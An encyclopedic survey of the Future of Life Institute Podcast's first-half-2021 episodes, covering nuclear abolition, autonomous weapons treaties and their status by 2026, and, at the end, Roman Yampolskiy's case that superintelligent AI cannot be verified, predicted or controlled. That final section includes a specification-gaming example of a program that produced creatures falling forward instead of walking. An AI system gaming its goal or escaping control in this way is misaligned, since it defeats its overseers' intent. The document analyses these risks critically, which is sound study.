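# The Future of Life Institute Podcast, January to June 2021

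## The programme and its format in early 2021

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is a long-form interview programme about the dangers powerful technologies pose to humanity and how to reduce them. Its producer, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a nonprofit that works on risks from artificial intelligence, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. According to the podcast directory Podm8, FLI makes grants, runs educational outreach, and advocates at the United Nations, in the US government and in European Union institutions. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who researches physics and machine learning, was its president in 2021. Its co-founders include the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre and the investor and programmer Jaan Tallinn, who both appeared on the show that spring. Filan (2025), who interviews researchers on a podcast about AI risk, counts FLI among the oldest and most prominent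 organisations concerned with AI and human survival.

Lucas Perry, who worked at FLI on AI and nuclear risk, hosted the programme. He and his guests use several terms that a newcomer needs to know. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. These speakers worry about it most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at human level or above, and for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A lethal autonomous weapon is one that can locate, select and attack human targets without human supervision.

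Between 8 January and 1 June 2021, FLI published nine items in the podcast's main feed, the list of episodes that subscribers receive. The dates and lengths below come from My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Future of Life Institute Podcast*, which reproduces that feed.

| Date (2021) | Guest | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Max Tegmark and the FLI team | 1:00:41 | Lessons of 2020 and aims for 2021 |
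| 22 January | Beatrice Fihn, director of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons | 1:17:56 | Eliminating nuclear weapons |
| 9 February | John Prendergast, psychologist and meditation teacher | 1:46:16 | Non-dual awareness and wisdom |
| 25 February | Stuart Russell, computer scientist, and Zachary Kallenborn, drone-swarm specialist | 1:39:48 | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| 20 March | Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 1:12:01 | Whether people can control, understand or explain AI |
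| 1 April | Joscha Bach, cognitive scientist, and Anthony Aguirre | 1:38:17 | The universe as computation; routes to a good future |
| 21 April | Jaan Tallinn | 1:26:37 | Existential risk and coordination |
| 20 May | Bart Selman, computer scientist | 1:41:03 | Promises and dangers of AI |
| 1 June | Nicolas Berggruen, investor and philanthropist | 1:08:16 | Power, wisdom and ideas |

The nine episodes total just under thirteen hours, an average of about 86 minutes each. For five of them, the URL on the Future of Life Institute's site gives a date one day earlier than the feed does. The Berggruen interview, for example, is dated 31 May on the site and 1 June in the feed. The next episode in the institute's own list is an interview with the Harvard professor Avi Loeb about an interstellar visitor. The list has no dates, so it doesn't show which day the Loeb interview was released.

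In the introduction to Future of Life Institute's *John Prendergast on Non-dual Awareness and Wisdom for the 21st Century*, Perry tells listeners that the conversation is a "special release" rather than an FLI Podcast episode, and a personal exploration that some of them may want to skip. Subscribers received it in the same feed as everything else, but it is much weaker evidence of what FLI thought as an organisation than of what interested Perry.

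### The end of the AI Alignment Podcast

This was the first half-year since early 2018 in which Perry was not also making the AI Alignment Podcast, FLI's interview series on alignment. The two programmes were always less distinct than their names suggest. Perry launched the alignment series on 4 April 2018 as a new run of conversations within the FLI podcast, welcoming listeners "back to the Future of Life Institute Podcast" (Future of Life Institute, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, 2018). FLI's newsletter editor, Kumar, listed an alignment episode with the philosopher Peter Singer under the heading "Three New FLI Podcasts" in *FLI OCTOBER, 2018 NEWSLETTER* (2018). *Stuart Russell's Recent Media Appearances* (2020), a notice from CHAI, the AI safety research group to which Russell belongs, described three alignment episodes as episodes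 of "the Future of Life Podcast".

In 2019 Ariel Conn presented the main programme, introducing herself as its host in Future of Life Institute's *The Climate Crisis as an Existential Threat*, while Perry presented the alignment series. By the end of 2020 Perry hosted both. The two series also shared a feed, where titles beginning "AIAP:" and "FLI Podcast:" alternate from at least late 2019 until the spring of 2020. Once Perry hosted both, little apart from the label distinguished them.

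The label then disappeared in stages. In *Our content*, the Future of Life Institute's dated archive of the series, the last title with the prefix "AI Alignment Podcast" belongs to an April 2020 overview of the field with Buck Shlegeris and Rohin Shah. The next entry, a June conversation between Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell, has no prefix. The institute's other programme lost its prefix at the same time; on Podm8, the last title with "FLI Podcast:" is dated 1 June 2020. FLI seems to have changed how it titled everything rather than started to wind down the alignment series, since it went on making alignment episodes through the summer.

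The last episode of the AI Alignment Podcast, with the researcher Andrew Critch, came out on 16 September 2020. The Future of Life Institute's notes for it use the phrase "this episode of the AI Alignment Podcast" and do not suggest that the series was ending. Yelizarova (2020), in *FLI September, 2020 Newsletter*, links to separate collections for the two shows and directs readers to the same apps for both. On 8 January 2021 Perry looked back on a year of "hosting the FLI Podcast and AI Alignment Podcast" without mentioning that either had finished, and a month later the notes to the Prendergast release still pointed to the alignment archive.

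The Future of Life Institute's podcast page now describes a limited series of 29 episodes that ran from 2018 to 2020. That description is retrospective, since the same page lists a series from 2023, and Perry had set no limit at the launch. The programmes already shared a feed, so the change was not a merger. FLI stopped adding episodes to one of them, apparently without comment, since none of these documents contains an announcement of the end or a reason for it.

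### What changed in the subjects

Listeners would have noticed the change in content more than the change of name. The final alignment episodes were demanding. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished outer alignment (whether the training objective captures what people want) from inner alignment (whether the trained system pursues that objective), and assessed three proposals for building safe advanced AI. Peter Railton discussed how machines might learn morality. Iason Gabriel of DeepMind asked how to choose values for AI when people disagree about them, and Critch argued that the most likely catastrophe would come from many AI systems and their owners competing in areas where commercial incentives do not cover safety.

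The podcast then covered cloud brightening as a response to climate change, secular Buddhism, nonviolent communication, Big Tech's influence on academic ethics research, the history of ideas with the physicist Sean Carroll, and the eradication of smallpox. Yampolskiy's episode in March 2021 was the first in six months to have the control of advanced AI as its main subject.

The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. The alignment series had also ranged widely, with David Pearce and Andrés Gómez Emilsson discussing personal identity in January 2020 and Paul Scharre discussing autonomous weapons that March. The main programme had covered AI research too. The Future of Life Institute's archive lists a January 2019 episode with Yampolskiy and David Krueger, on the previous year's AI breakthroughs, under the "FLI Podcast" title. The spiritual strand also predated 2021. In the Future of Life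 Institute's *Stephen Batchelor on Awakening, Embracing Existential Risk, and Secular Buddhism* (2020), Perry reminded the audience that they had often heard about the race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it, a formula Perry credits to Tegmark and others. Perry used it again with Prendergast in February 2021 and with Berggruen in June.

No researcher came on in these months to explain a particular technical method for aligning AI, as some earlier guests had. Hubinger had done so, and in December 2019 Jan Leike had explained recursive reward modelling, a scheme he was developing at DeepMind. Of the 2021 guests, Yampolskiy came closest, but his subject was the limits of any such method.

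### How Perry built an episode

Future of Life Institute's *Beatrice Fihn on the Total Elimination of Nuclear Weapons* (2021) is a typical episode. It begins with Perry speaking alone for almost four and a half minutes. Perry introduces Fihn, explains what the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons prohibits, and outlines the policies they will discuss. The treaty came into force on the day the episode was released. Perry then quotes the writer James P. Carse on strength, compares nuclear states to bullies, and suggests that people give the weapons their prestige and could take it away. This introduction helps listeners who want a frame, but it is not neutral, because Perry offers an argument for abolition before Fihn has spoken.

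The interview fills the remaining 73 minutes. Perry asks broad questions, allows long answers, and joins the discussion himself, citing FLI's list of more than thirty occasions when nuclear war nearly began by accident. Twenty timestamps divide the recording, and the longest section, at 23 minutes, covers the total elimination of nuclear weapons. The web page also has a transcript.

Most of these features predated 2021. FLI published a transcript with the first alignment episode in 2018, and timestamps appeared in the feed by November 2019. The appeal for donations at the foot of the notes, which thanks "listeners like you", first appeared on 31 December 2019. A listener survey accompanied episodes from 30 April to 15 June 2020. A new one appeared with the Prendergast release of 9 February 2021 and with every later item in the table.

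The notices changed with FLI's business. In spring 2020 FLI had used them to ask for nominations for the Future of Life Award, its prize for unsung benefactors of humanity. On 25 February 2021 the notes advertised a new website about lethal autonomous weapons, and on 20 March and 1 April they advertised three policy jobs at FLI. The February episode was itself part of a campaign as well as an interview, since Emilia Javorsky of FLI spoke about autonomous weapons for five minutes before the discussion with Russell and Kallenborn began.

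### The team episode as a statement of aims

FLI was open about this purpose. In Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark and the FLI Team on 2020 and Existential Risk Reduction* (2021), Perry asked six colleagues what their favourite project of 2020 had been, what the year had taught them and what was needed in 2021, and also answered these questions himself.

Perry's own favourite was the podcasting, which Perry valued as public outreach. Perry argued that people who work on existential risk overestimate how much others know about it. In Perry's view, the public and governments lack even a simple understanding of the subject and so do not take it seriously, which leaves everyone exposed. Outreach should therefore aim at both a broad audience and officials who can shape laws and institutions. The programme was meant to do this by interviewing experts in depth and using famous guests, such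 as Sam Harris and Yuval Noah Harari, to attract new listeners. This aim partly explains the breadth of the guest list, though Perry did not link it to the end of the alignment series.

Perry reported that the audience had grown by 23% in 2020, to about 300,000 listens. If both numbers measure the same thing, there were around 244,000 listens in 2019. Perry did not say whether a "listen" meant a download or a completed hour, and the total presumably includes older episodes. By comparison, a single YouTube video that FLI had worked on, narrated by Stephen Fry, had about a million views. The figures show a steady specialist audience, but they do not measure whether any official changed a decision after listening, and Perry's argument depends on that.

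On the lessons of the year the team mostly agreed. COVID-19 had shown that disasters happen and that governments handle them badly, even though, as several speakers stressed, this one was mild by the standards of the field. Aguirre called it almost a best case and asked listeners to imagine the same response to a virus with the 30% fatality rate of smallpox. Tegmark thought that memory made the difference: South Korea, with more than 50 million people, had suffered about 500 deaths because it remembered SARS. (One country makes a thin sample, as the comparison leaves out everything else that set South Korea apart.)

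Aguirre's remedy was to teach institutions expected value. They tend to pick the likeliest future and plan for that, whereas they ought to multiply the probability of each outcome by its cost. Suppose a pandemic has a 10% chance of striking within a decade and would cost $20 trillion, which is in the range Aguirre had in mind. The expected loss is then

0.10 × $20 trillion = $2 trillion,

and spending $100 billion on prevention looks cheap. Strictly, the sum needs another number, which Aguirre left out: how far the spending would lower the risk. The bar is low, however. At these figures, $100 billion pays for itself if it cuts the chance of a pandemic by half a percentage point.

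David Nicholson, who ran the Future of Life Award, disagreed with this whole style of reasoning. Nicholson argued that the field responds to dangers created by technical thinking with more technical thinking, and that citing existential risk will not persuade anyone who believes that nuclear weapons keep the peace. Nicholson wanted people to begin by asking how they came to have this relationship to such objects, and to rethink their values from there. This view was unusual within FLI and close to Perry's interest in wisdom. It also gives governments much less to act on than Aguirre's arithmetic.

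Jared Brown described FLI's comments on the European Union's plans for AI regulation, which focused on systems that keep learning after they are sold, so that the product in use a year later is not the one a regulator checked. Aguirre's favourite project was a policy paper on "AI loyalty", written with Gaia Dempsey, Harry Surden and Peter Reiner. A doctor or lawyer has to put the client's interests first, Aguirre said, but Alexa works for Amazon and Google's assistant for Google, and a user cannot tell when a recommendation or even a driving route serves the company instead. A loyal system would work primarily for its user, and would resolve conflicts of interest in the user's favour or at least disclose them. Aguirre expected loyal systems to sell, because people would confide in an assistant they had good reason to trust, and the assistant could then do more for them. In a pandemic, for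 example, it could share only the personal data that contact tracing requires.

Aguirre's proposal favours the user over the designer on an old alignment question. In the Future of Life Institute's first alignment episode, Hadfield-Menell had pointed out that even a system with one designer and one user requires a choice between the designer's control and responsiveness to the user, and that the choice matters for misuse. Favouring the user works well against a company that exploits its customers, but less well against a customer who means to harm someone else.

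Tucker Davey said that much of the apparent progress in AI safety might be false because of "substantial ethics-washing in the community", in which companies sponsor ethics work to look responsible and avoid regulation. Davey thought the field needed allies at the big technology firms and did not want to break with them, but called for independent representatives and for press coverage of the firms' influence on safety and ethics boards. Davey named no company and gave no example. Tegmark, whose favourite paper of the year compared Big Tech's handling of critics with Big Tobacco's, offered some support. Mohamed Abdalla, who co-wrote that paper, had been Perry's guest in November.

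### Later history

AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, launched in December 2020, just before these episodes, with a narrower focus. In *About*, Filan describes it as a series of conversations with researchers about their papers and how the work might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Some of the last episodes of FLI's alignment series had taken a similar form, with Gabriel and Critch each discussing a recent paper, but Filan does not mention any link there between AXRP's launch and the end of that series.

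Technical alignment soon returned to the FLI show. On 2 November 2021 Rohin Shah, who had appeared in the alignment series in 2019 and 2020, discussed inner and outer alignment and the work of DeepMind's safety team (Metacast, *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*, 2021). This episode was not part of a separate series. The institute's archive has a gap from February to October 2022. Gus Docker now hosts the programme, which the institute describes as weekly. Recent subjects include AI companions, the testing of AI systems and a proposed global ban on superintelligence.

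## Nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons

Two of the nine episodes were about weapons. In both, the guests wanted governments to ban weapons that several powerful governments intended to keep. Fihn's organisation, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, had helped bring about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect on the day the Future of Life Institute released the interview. The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, stockpile, station, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to help anyone else do so.

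### Whether nuclear use is inevitable

Fihn argues that because the risk of nuclear use is above zero every year, the weapons will eventually be used if states keep them forever. She concludes that only eliminating them can guarantee that nobody uses them.

Fihn pointed to nine nuclear-armed states, more than ever before, and to warning systems so complex that some faults appear only when several things go wrong together. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw his equipment report incoming American missiles and decided, relying only on his judgement, that it was wrong. Fihn added that outsiders know little about accidents in India, Pakistan or even France.

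Fihn gave no figure for the yearly risk, so suppose it is 1%. The chance of getting through 70 years without nuclear use is then

0.99^70 ≈ 0.49,

or slightly worse than even. Over 500 years it is under 1%. (By 2021 the world had gone about 75 years without nuclear use in war. At 1% a year that had a 47% chance of happening, so the record neither supports the figure nor rules it out.)

However, the second part does not follow from the first. If the yearly risk falls fast enough, it can stay above zero forever and still leave a good chance that nobody ever uses the weapons. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and each year's risk is 5% lower than the last, the yearly risks add up to 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2, and the chance that the weapons are never used is about 82%. Eventual use is certain only if the yearly risks add up to infinity, and even then the certainty may be of no use as a guide to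 policy. If the risk is 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third and so on, the weapons are certain to be used eventually, but the chance that they have been used does not reach one half for about 10^30 years.

Fihn's argument therefore depends on the world repeatedly returning to some level of risk. Her reason for expecting this was that there will always be conflict and good times give way to bad. Perry doubted it, saying that human nature is still evolving and might one day make the weapons irrelevant. Neither had much evidence, and it is hard to think what evidence could settle a question about centuries. Fihn's assumption seems safer for planning, because the improvement Perry hoped for would have to last through every future government of the nine nuclear-armed countries.

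The third part is overstated too. Fihn also said that any government that wants nuclear weapons can have them, as North Korea had shown. If so, a disarmed world would still carry some risk each year, because a state could rearm in a crisis. The defensible claim is that elimination would make the risk much smaller. That is enough for Aguirre's expected-value calculation, which doesn't require anything to be inevitable.

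### Deterrence

Perry argued in earnest for nuclear deterrence. He compared nuclear powers to two people in separate rooms full of gasoline, each holding a Molotov cocktail. If one gives theirs up, the other can still throw. In his view, nuclear weapons restrain the worst rulers and let a small state such as North Korea hold off a much larger one. He recalled the toll of stopping fascism in the Second World War and did not believe that the impulse behind it had gone away.

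Fihn answered that landmines in the garden would probably deter a burglar, but the children would step on them too. Perry saw that this shows a deterrent can be unsafe, but not that the owner can do without one. The owner could mark the mines, just as a state could make its arsenal more reliable.

Fihn's argument about credibility is better. A threat works only if the state is willing and prepared to carry it out, and "if you mean it, it can happen." Engineers can reduce the chance of an accident, but they can't remove the chance of deliberate use without also removing the threat.

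South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, and Brazil, Sweden and Switzerland looked into building them and stopped. Of the roughly 180 countries that have none, Fihn counted about 150 that do not accept nuclear weapons as a legitimate form of protection at all. That figure presumably excludes allies that rely on American nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that most states can be secure without nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence about the cases Perry raised, Iran and North Korea, whose governments fear intervention by a far stronger power.

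Perry also suggested that American institutions made the United States a safer owner of nuclear weapons than most. Fihn, speaking in the last days of Donald Trump's first term, replied that from Switzerland the country looked "pretty shaky". Perry was not persuaded, and wondered whether he needed to be "exorcised" of the belief that the weapons were still necessary.

### The interim proposals

Perry thought it would be easier to agree on smaller steps, and the two discussed four of them:

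- a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which China and India had already made
- an end to the US president's sole authority to order a launch
- an end to hair-trigger alert, which keeps missiles ready to fire within minutes
- the retirement of land-based missiles, leaving submarines and bombers

The last two are connected. Each side knows where the other's silos are, so it has to launch its missiles quickly or risk losing them, and it might do so because of a false alarm. Submarines and bombers could retaliate days later. Perry argued that a few hundred weapons on submarines and bombers would deter as well as thousands. He looked up Russia's hundredth-largest city, Abakan, which has 186,000 people, and asked what purpose the rest of the weapons could serve.

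Fihn supported all four steps but expected them to remain stalled. A president who has to consult others responds more slowly. A country that rules out first use gives its enemies more room in a conventional war, and it gives up the option of a nuclear reply to a chemical or biological attack. When Barack Obama considered such a promise, allies including Japan and Poland objected. The promise would also be a policy rather than a law, so a leader could drop it in a crisis. On the fourth step, Perry worried that better sensors might one day make submarines easier to find.

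Fihn saw one trade-off behind these objections, in which anything that makes use less likely also weakens the threat of use, so Fihn wanted to attack the belief in deterrence while pursuing the smaller steps. The trade-off is real for no first use, but it seems much weaker for ending hair-trigger alert. A state that waits to check whether an attack is real loses little of its ability to retaliate, as long as enough of its weapons survive. Perry's position on that point looks stronger than Fihn allowed.

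### Power as something people bestow

Perry's introduction had suggested that people give power to nuclear weapons and could take some of it back. Fihn largely agreed, saying that much of the weapons' power lies in awe and fear, and that nobody calls a terrorist in a suicide vest powerful. Fihn added that Kim Jong-un had led a country few listened to, and then met an American president in Singapore.

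Near the end of the interview, Perry identified a limit to the idea by distinguishing the political standing that others grant a nuclear state from the physical power of the bomb. Other governments can withdraw that standing, which might make nuclear weapons less attractive to the next state that considers them. But deterrence rests on the bomb's power to destroy a city, which does not depend on what the inhabitants believe about prestige.

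The treaty is meant to take away the standing that nuclear weapons have. Fihn modelled it on the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, and compared it to a smoking ban, which can't make people quit but can make them smoke outside. Campaigners would use it to press banks and pension funds to stop investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. It also obliges members to help people harmed by nuclear use and testing, which they can do even if no nuclear-armed state ever joins. Fihn took the nuclear states' hatred of the treaty as a sign that it was working, but this is weak evidence, since a government can resent being embarrassed without changing what it does.

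### From autonomy to mass killing

A month after Fihn's interview, in Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell brought up the same Cold War false alarms to explain why autonomous weapons could start wars by accident. Petrov had time to doubt his equipment, but once fighting moves faster than people can react, a military is tempted to automate its response. If the automated system mistakes something else for an attack, it responds anyway, and the other side's system then responds to a real attack.

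Russell treated this as an older worry, along with the worry that such weapons would kill civilians by mistake. Mistakes should become rarer as the technology improves, and some people even argue that this creates a duty to build the weapons. Russell's main argument is about scale and does not depend on mistakes. If weapons need no human supervisors, the number of people available no longer limits how many an attacker can use at once. The attacker can then kill more people by adding hardware, just as Google answers more queries by adding computers rather than staff. Russell concluded that this makes autonomous weapons cheap weapons of mass destruction. Greater precision does not solve the problem, because an attacker who wants to kill civilians can target them precisely.

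Kallenborn also classed drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction, but for a different reason. He argued that such weapons combine great harm with a lack of control over it, as when the wind carries a chemical agent towards civilians. Drones in a swarm share information, so one drone's error can spread to the others. If each of 10,000 drones makes one mistake in every 10,000 decisions and they act separately, one mistake can be expected each time they all decide. If the drone that makes it passes it on, there may be 10,000 mistakes. A swarm can also go wrong when every drone reads its own information correctly, because many drones following simple rules can produce behaviour that nobody planned. More supervision would not solve this, because people can't follow so many drones in a battle, which also gives militaries a reason to want more autonomy.

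Some specialists reserve the term "weapon of mass destruction" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or for nuclear weapons alone. Kallenborn replied that an early United Nations definition had left room for new weapons of comparable effect. He thought an extremely large drone swarm might do as much harm as the atomic bombs of 1945, but granted that no swarm was likely to match the largest hydrogen bombs. Russell thought comparing explosive force was incomplete, because an attacker could use a swarm to coerce a whole city and leave its buildings standing.

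### Definitions and proliferation

Russell and Kallenborn disagreed more about how to define autonomous weapons than about how dangerous they are. Russell was content with the definition being developed at the UN. He thought any definition would leave out some dangerous weapons or include some harmless ones, and that trying to perfect it delayed the decision about what to do. Kallenborn thought precision mattered. If one government means only weapons that target people and another includes those that target vehicles, they are negotiating about different things. Even a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, though militaries leave it out of the discussion.

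They also differed over how far the weapons would spread. Russell dismissed the idea that only disciplined Western forces would have mass-produced swarms, and pointed to the 75 million Kalashnikov rifles in private hands. Kallenborn expected small drones to spread in this way, but not large systems that combine advanced vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. He cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, whose biological weapons programme had failed despite ample funding. Russell answered that no company had been selling biological weapons, whereas companies already advertised autonomous ones. By then they disagreed little, because Russell had meant small weapons all along.

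Perry objected that the software and the know-how would spread anyway. Russell conceded this for the software, and agreed that governments could not prevent attacks with a few dozen weapons. But he argued that mass killing would require mass-produced weapons, and that governments can license factories and monitor sales, as they do with the ingredients of chemical weapons.

### Two partial bans

Russell preferred a general ban but doubted that the United States and Russia would accept one. The fallback was to let the major powers keep autonomous tanks and submarines but ban small anti-personnel weapons, perhaps those with a payload below 5 or 20 kilograms. The precedent is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams but kept their large artillery shells. Both limits go by weight and leave the great powers their biggest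 weapons, but the governments of 1868 wanted to spare soldiers needless injury, while Russell wanted to stop proliferation and massacre. Such a ban would do little about accidental escalation between the major powers, which Russell still considered a real danger.

Kallenborn suggested extending UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. This helps to explain why he cared whether swarms are classed as weapons of mass destruction, because governments that accept the label already have a legal model to copy. But the resolution is aimed at non-state groups, so extending it would not stop governments from building swarms, whereas Russell's proposal would limit what armies may own.

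### Attribution and verification

Any rule needs a way to catch those who break it. Kallenborn was fairly hopeful about tracing an attack, because a large swarm leaves wreckage for investigators to examine. Russell was less hopeful, because where a drone was made does not show who used it, just as a mortar bomb made in Vietnam does not show that Vietnam fired it.

Russell would not rely on stigma alone, without verification. Perry had cited the Biological Weapons Convention as a ban that held without inspections, and Fihn had also used it as a model, but Russell pointed out that the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. This is also a problem for the case for abolishing nuclear weapons, because a secret nuclear arsenal would matter more if everyone else had disarmed.

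Software makes the problem worse, since a programmer can turn a supervised weapon into an autonomous one without changing the hardware. Russell therefore wanted a treaty to forbid any weapon that a software change could make autonomous. He wanted, at a minimum, no physical connection between the firing mechanism and the onboard computer, and human control stations in proportion to the number of weapons. An inspector who found millions of weapons but only five stations could conclude that the weapons were meant to operate autonomously. Russell admitted that a state might still use an AI system to operate the stations.

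Kallenborn thought swarms might be easier to verify than single weapons. Nobody can direct 10,000 drones by hand, so seeing that many fly together is evidence of autonomy. Other governments could then punish or shame the user, as some did after Syria used sarin. He accepted that this would achieve little between major powers already at war.

### A precedent for governing AI

Emilia Javorsky, who led FLI's advocacy on autonomous weapons, opened the episode by arguing that a ban would do more than protect people from drones. She said people celebrate biotechnology for its vaccines and cures partly because governments stigmatised its use as a weapon early on, whereas nuclear weapons have held back civilian nuclear power for decades. She also argued that if the world cannot agree that AI should not decide to kill people, it is unlikely to manage the harder decisions that follow. Russell added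 that countries need not treat AI as a race, because a human-level system would produce nearly unlimited wealth and one country could have a copy without taking anything from another.

A ban would probably help as they hoped, by building trust and channels for talks. It is much less certain that failure here would mean failure elsewhere. Governments resist limits on weapons more than on anything else, so this may be a hard place to start, and an agreement on some civilian use of AI could come first. Another difficulty, according to Kallenborn, is that most arms bans have followed widespread use of the weapon. He thought only fear could bring one about sooner. Russell cited biological weapons as a case in which governments had mostly acted in time.

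### The negotiations by the end of 2026

The prohibition treaty has grown to 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026). The nine nuclear-armed states have not joined, nor have NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists as being under the American nuclear umbrella. At the first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, the parties adopted a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as Jiji Press (2026) reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*. They also agreed on a mechanism to help victims, but Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) notes that they left its long-term funding unsettled. The conference's president, a South African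 ambassador, said the idea that states could keep the weapons forever and never use them "defies credibility", which is almost exactly Fihn's central argument.

New START, the 2010 treaty that capped the American and Russian arsenals, was weeks from expiring when Fihn spoke. She wanted the incoming Biden administration to extend it, but said an extension would not be a step forward. The two countries did extend it, but it expired in February 2026 with no successor, leaving them without binding limits for the first time since 1972. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described a complete lack of dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement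 that included China. Fihn had called that demand dishonest in 2021, when China had about 300 warheads. In November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports no timetable and no plans for arms-control talks.

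The UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced no treaty. On 21 November 2026 the countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak wording to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Fihn, who now runs a different advocacy group, and Tegmark criticised the result. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say armed drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but have not been widely deployed. There may still be time for the early ban that Russell wanted.

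That is difficult in the forum because its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The nuclear campaigners got their treaty by going ahead without the nuclear powers. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could do the same, but neither the United States nor Russia would probably sign the treaty.

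## Whether advanced AI can be understood and controlled

Russell wanted a weapons treaty to restrict hardware, because a programmer can change software without leaving anything for an inspector to see. Roman Yampolskiy, who directs a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville, thinks the trouble with software goes deeper. In Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), he argued that nobody will be able to control a system far more intelligent than people, including those who build it. The episode drew on three of his papers, for which FLI and Jaan Tallinn had supplied part of the funding. The argument runs roughly as follows:

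- To control a system, people must understand what it is doing, foresee what it is likely to do, and be able to undo the result.
- No general test can show in advance that a program is safe.
- People cannot predict all the decisions of something more intelligent than they are.
- They could not follow an accurate explanation of those decisions, and an explanation they could follow would leave things out.
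- Every way of directing the system gives up some safety or some control.
- When all of humanity is at stake, even a small chance of failure is too much.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) applies this to what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that engineers can fully verify a simple program, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe.

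### Testing a program for safety

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program, the tester, could do this. A programmer could then write a second program that takes the text of any program, uses the tester to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program stops if the tester's answer is "runs forever" and runs forever if the answer is "stops", so the tester is wrong either way.

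The same reasoning works for harm. Let P be any program that is harmless in itself, and let Q be a program that runs P and then, if P ever finishes, does something harmful. Q is harmless exactly when P never stops. A test that could sort all programs into harmful and harmless would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such test exists. Yampolskiy quotes a proof of this kind by Alfonseca and colleagues. Rice's theorem, from 1953, is more general: no program can decide, for all programs, any property of their behaviour that some have and others lack. (The property has to concern behaviour. It is easy to test whether a program is longer than a thousand lines.)

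Perry asked why people could not tell whether a program is safe by reading its code. Yampolskiy answered that reading the code is much the same as running it, and that someone who watches a program for ten minutes learns nothing about what it will do in the eleventh, when it may kill them.

Yampolskiy raised the obvious objection himself. Engineers design their systems, so they don't need a test that works on arbitrary code, as they would if aliens had beamed it to them. Russell has argued this too. Yampolskiy replied that most AGI projects do no safety work, and so in effect they hand the world arbitrary code. He guessed in the interview that 10 projects in 100 had a safety team. In the paper Yampolskiy starts from attendance at a big machine-learning conference, where perhaps 100 of 10,000 researchers go to a safety workshop. If those 100 are ten times as productive as the rest, their share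 of the work is

(100 × 10) / (100 × 10 + 9,900) ≈ 9%,

which leaves a 91% chance that the first AGI comes from people who did not design it for safety.

Conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build AGI, since a few rich laboratories may matter more than all the other attendees. More importantly, the reply confuses carelessness with arbitrariness. In Rice's theorem, "arbitrary" means that the test must work on every possible program. A careless team still produces one particular program, and the theorem does not rule out proving that program safe. Nor does it rule out a cautious test that sometimes returns "unproven". Engineers could refuse to run anything that failed to pass, but they would then reject many harmless programs and perhaps all the useful ones.

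The practical obstacles are more serious than the theorem. To prove a system harmless, someone has to define harm mathematically, model the world in which the system acts, and repeat the proof for every new version of the code. Yampolskiy lists these difficulties too. They are good reasons to doubt that anyone will soon prove a powerful system safe, although better methods could reduce them, unlike the limit the theorem sets.

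### Prediction

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof that people cannot predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could predict them all could also make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

This rules out only complete prediction. A weak chess player can often foresee a grandmaster's forced reply. Yampolskiy grants that statistical prediction remains possible, and that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could expect it to try to win without knowing its next move. The outcome usually matters more for safety than the moves, but he responds that a system can do great damage while pursuing a goal that people predicted correctly. In the interview, he described a program meant to evolve simulated creatures that walk. Because walking is hard,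 it produced tall creatures that fell forward.

### Explanation

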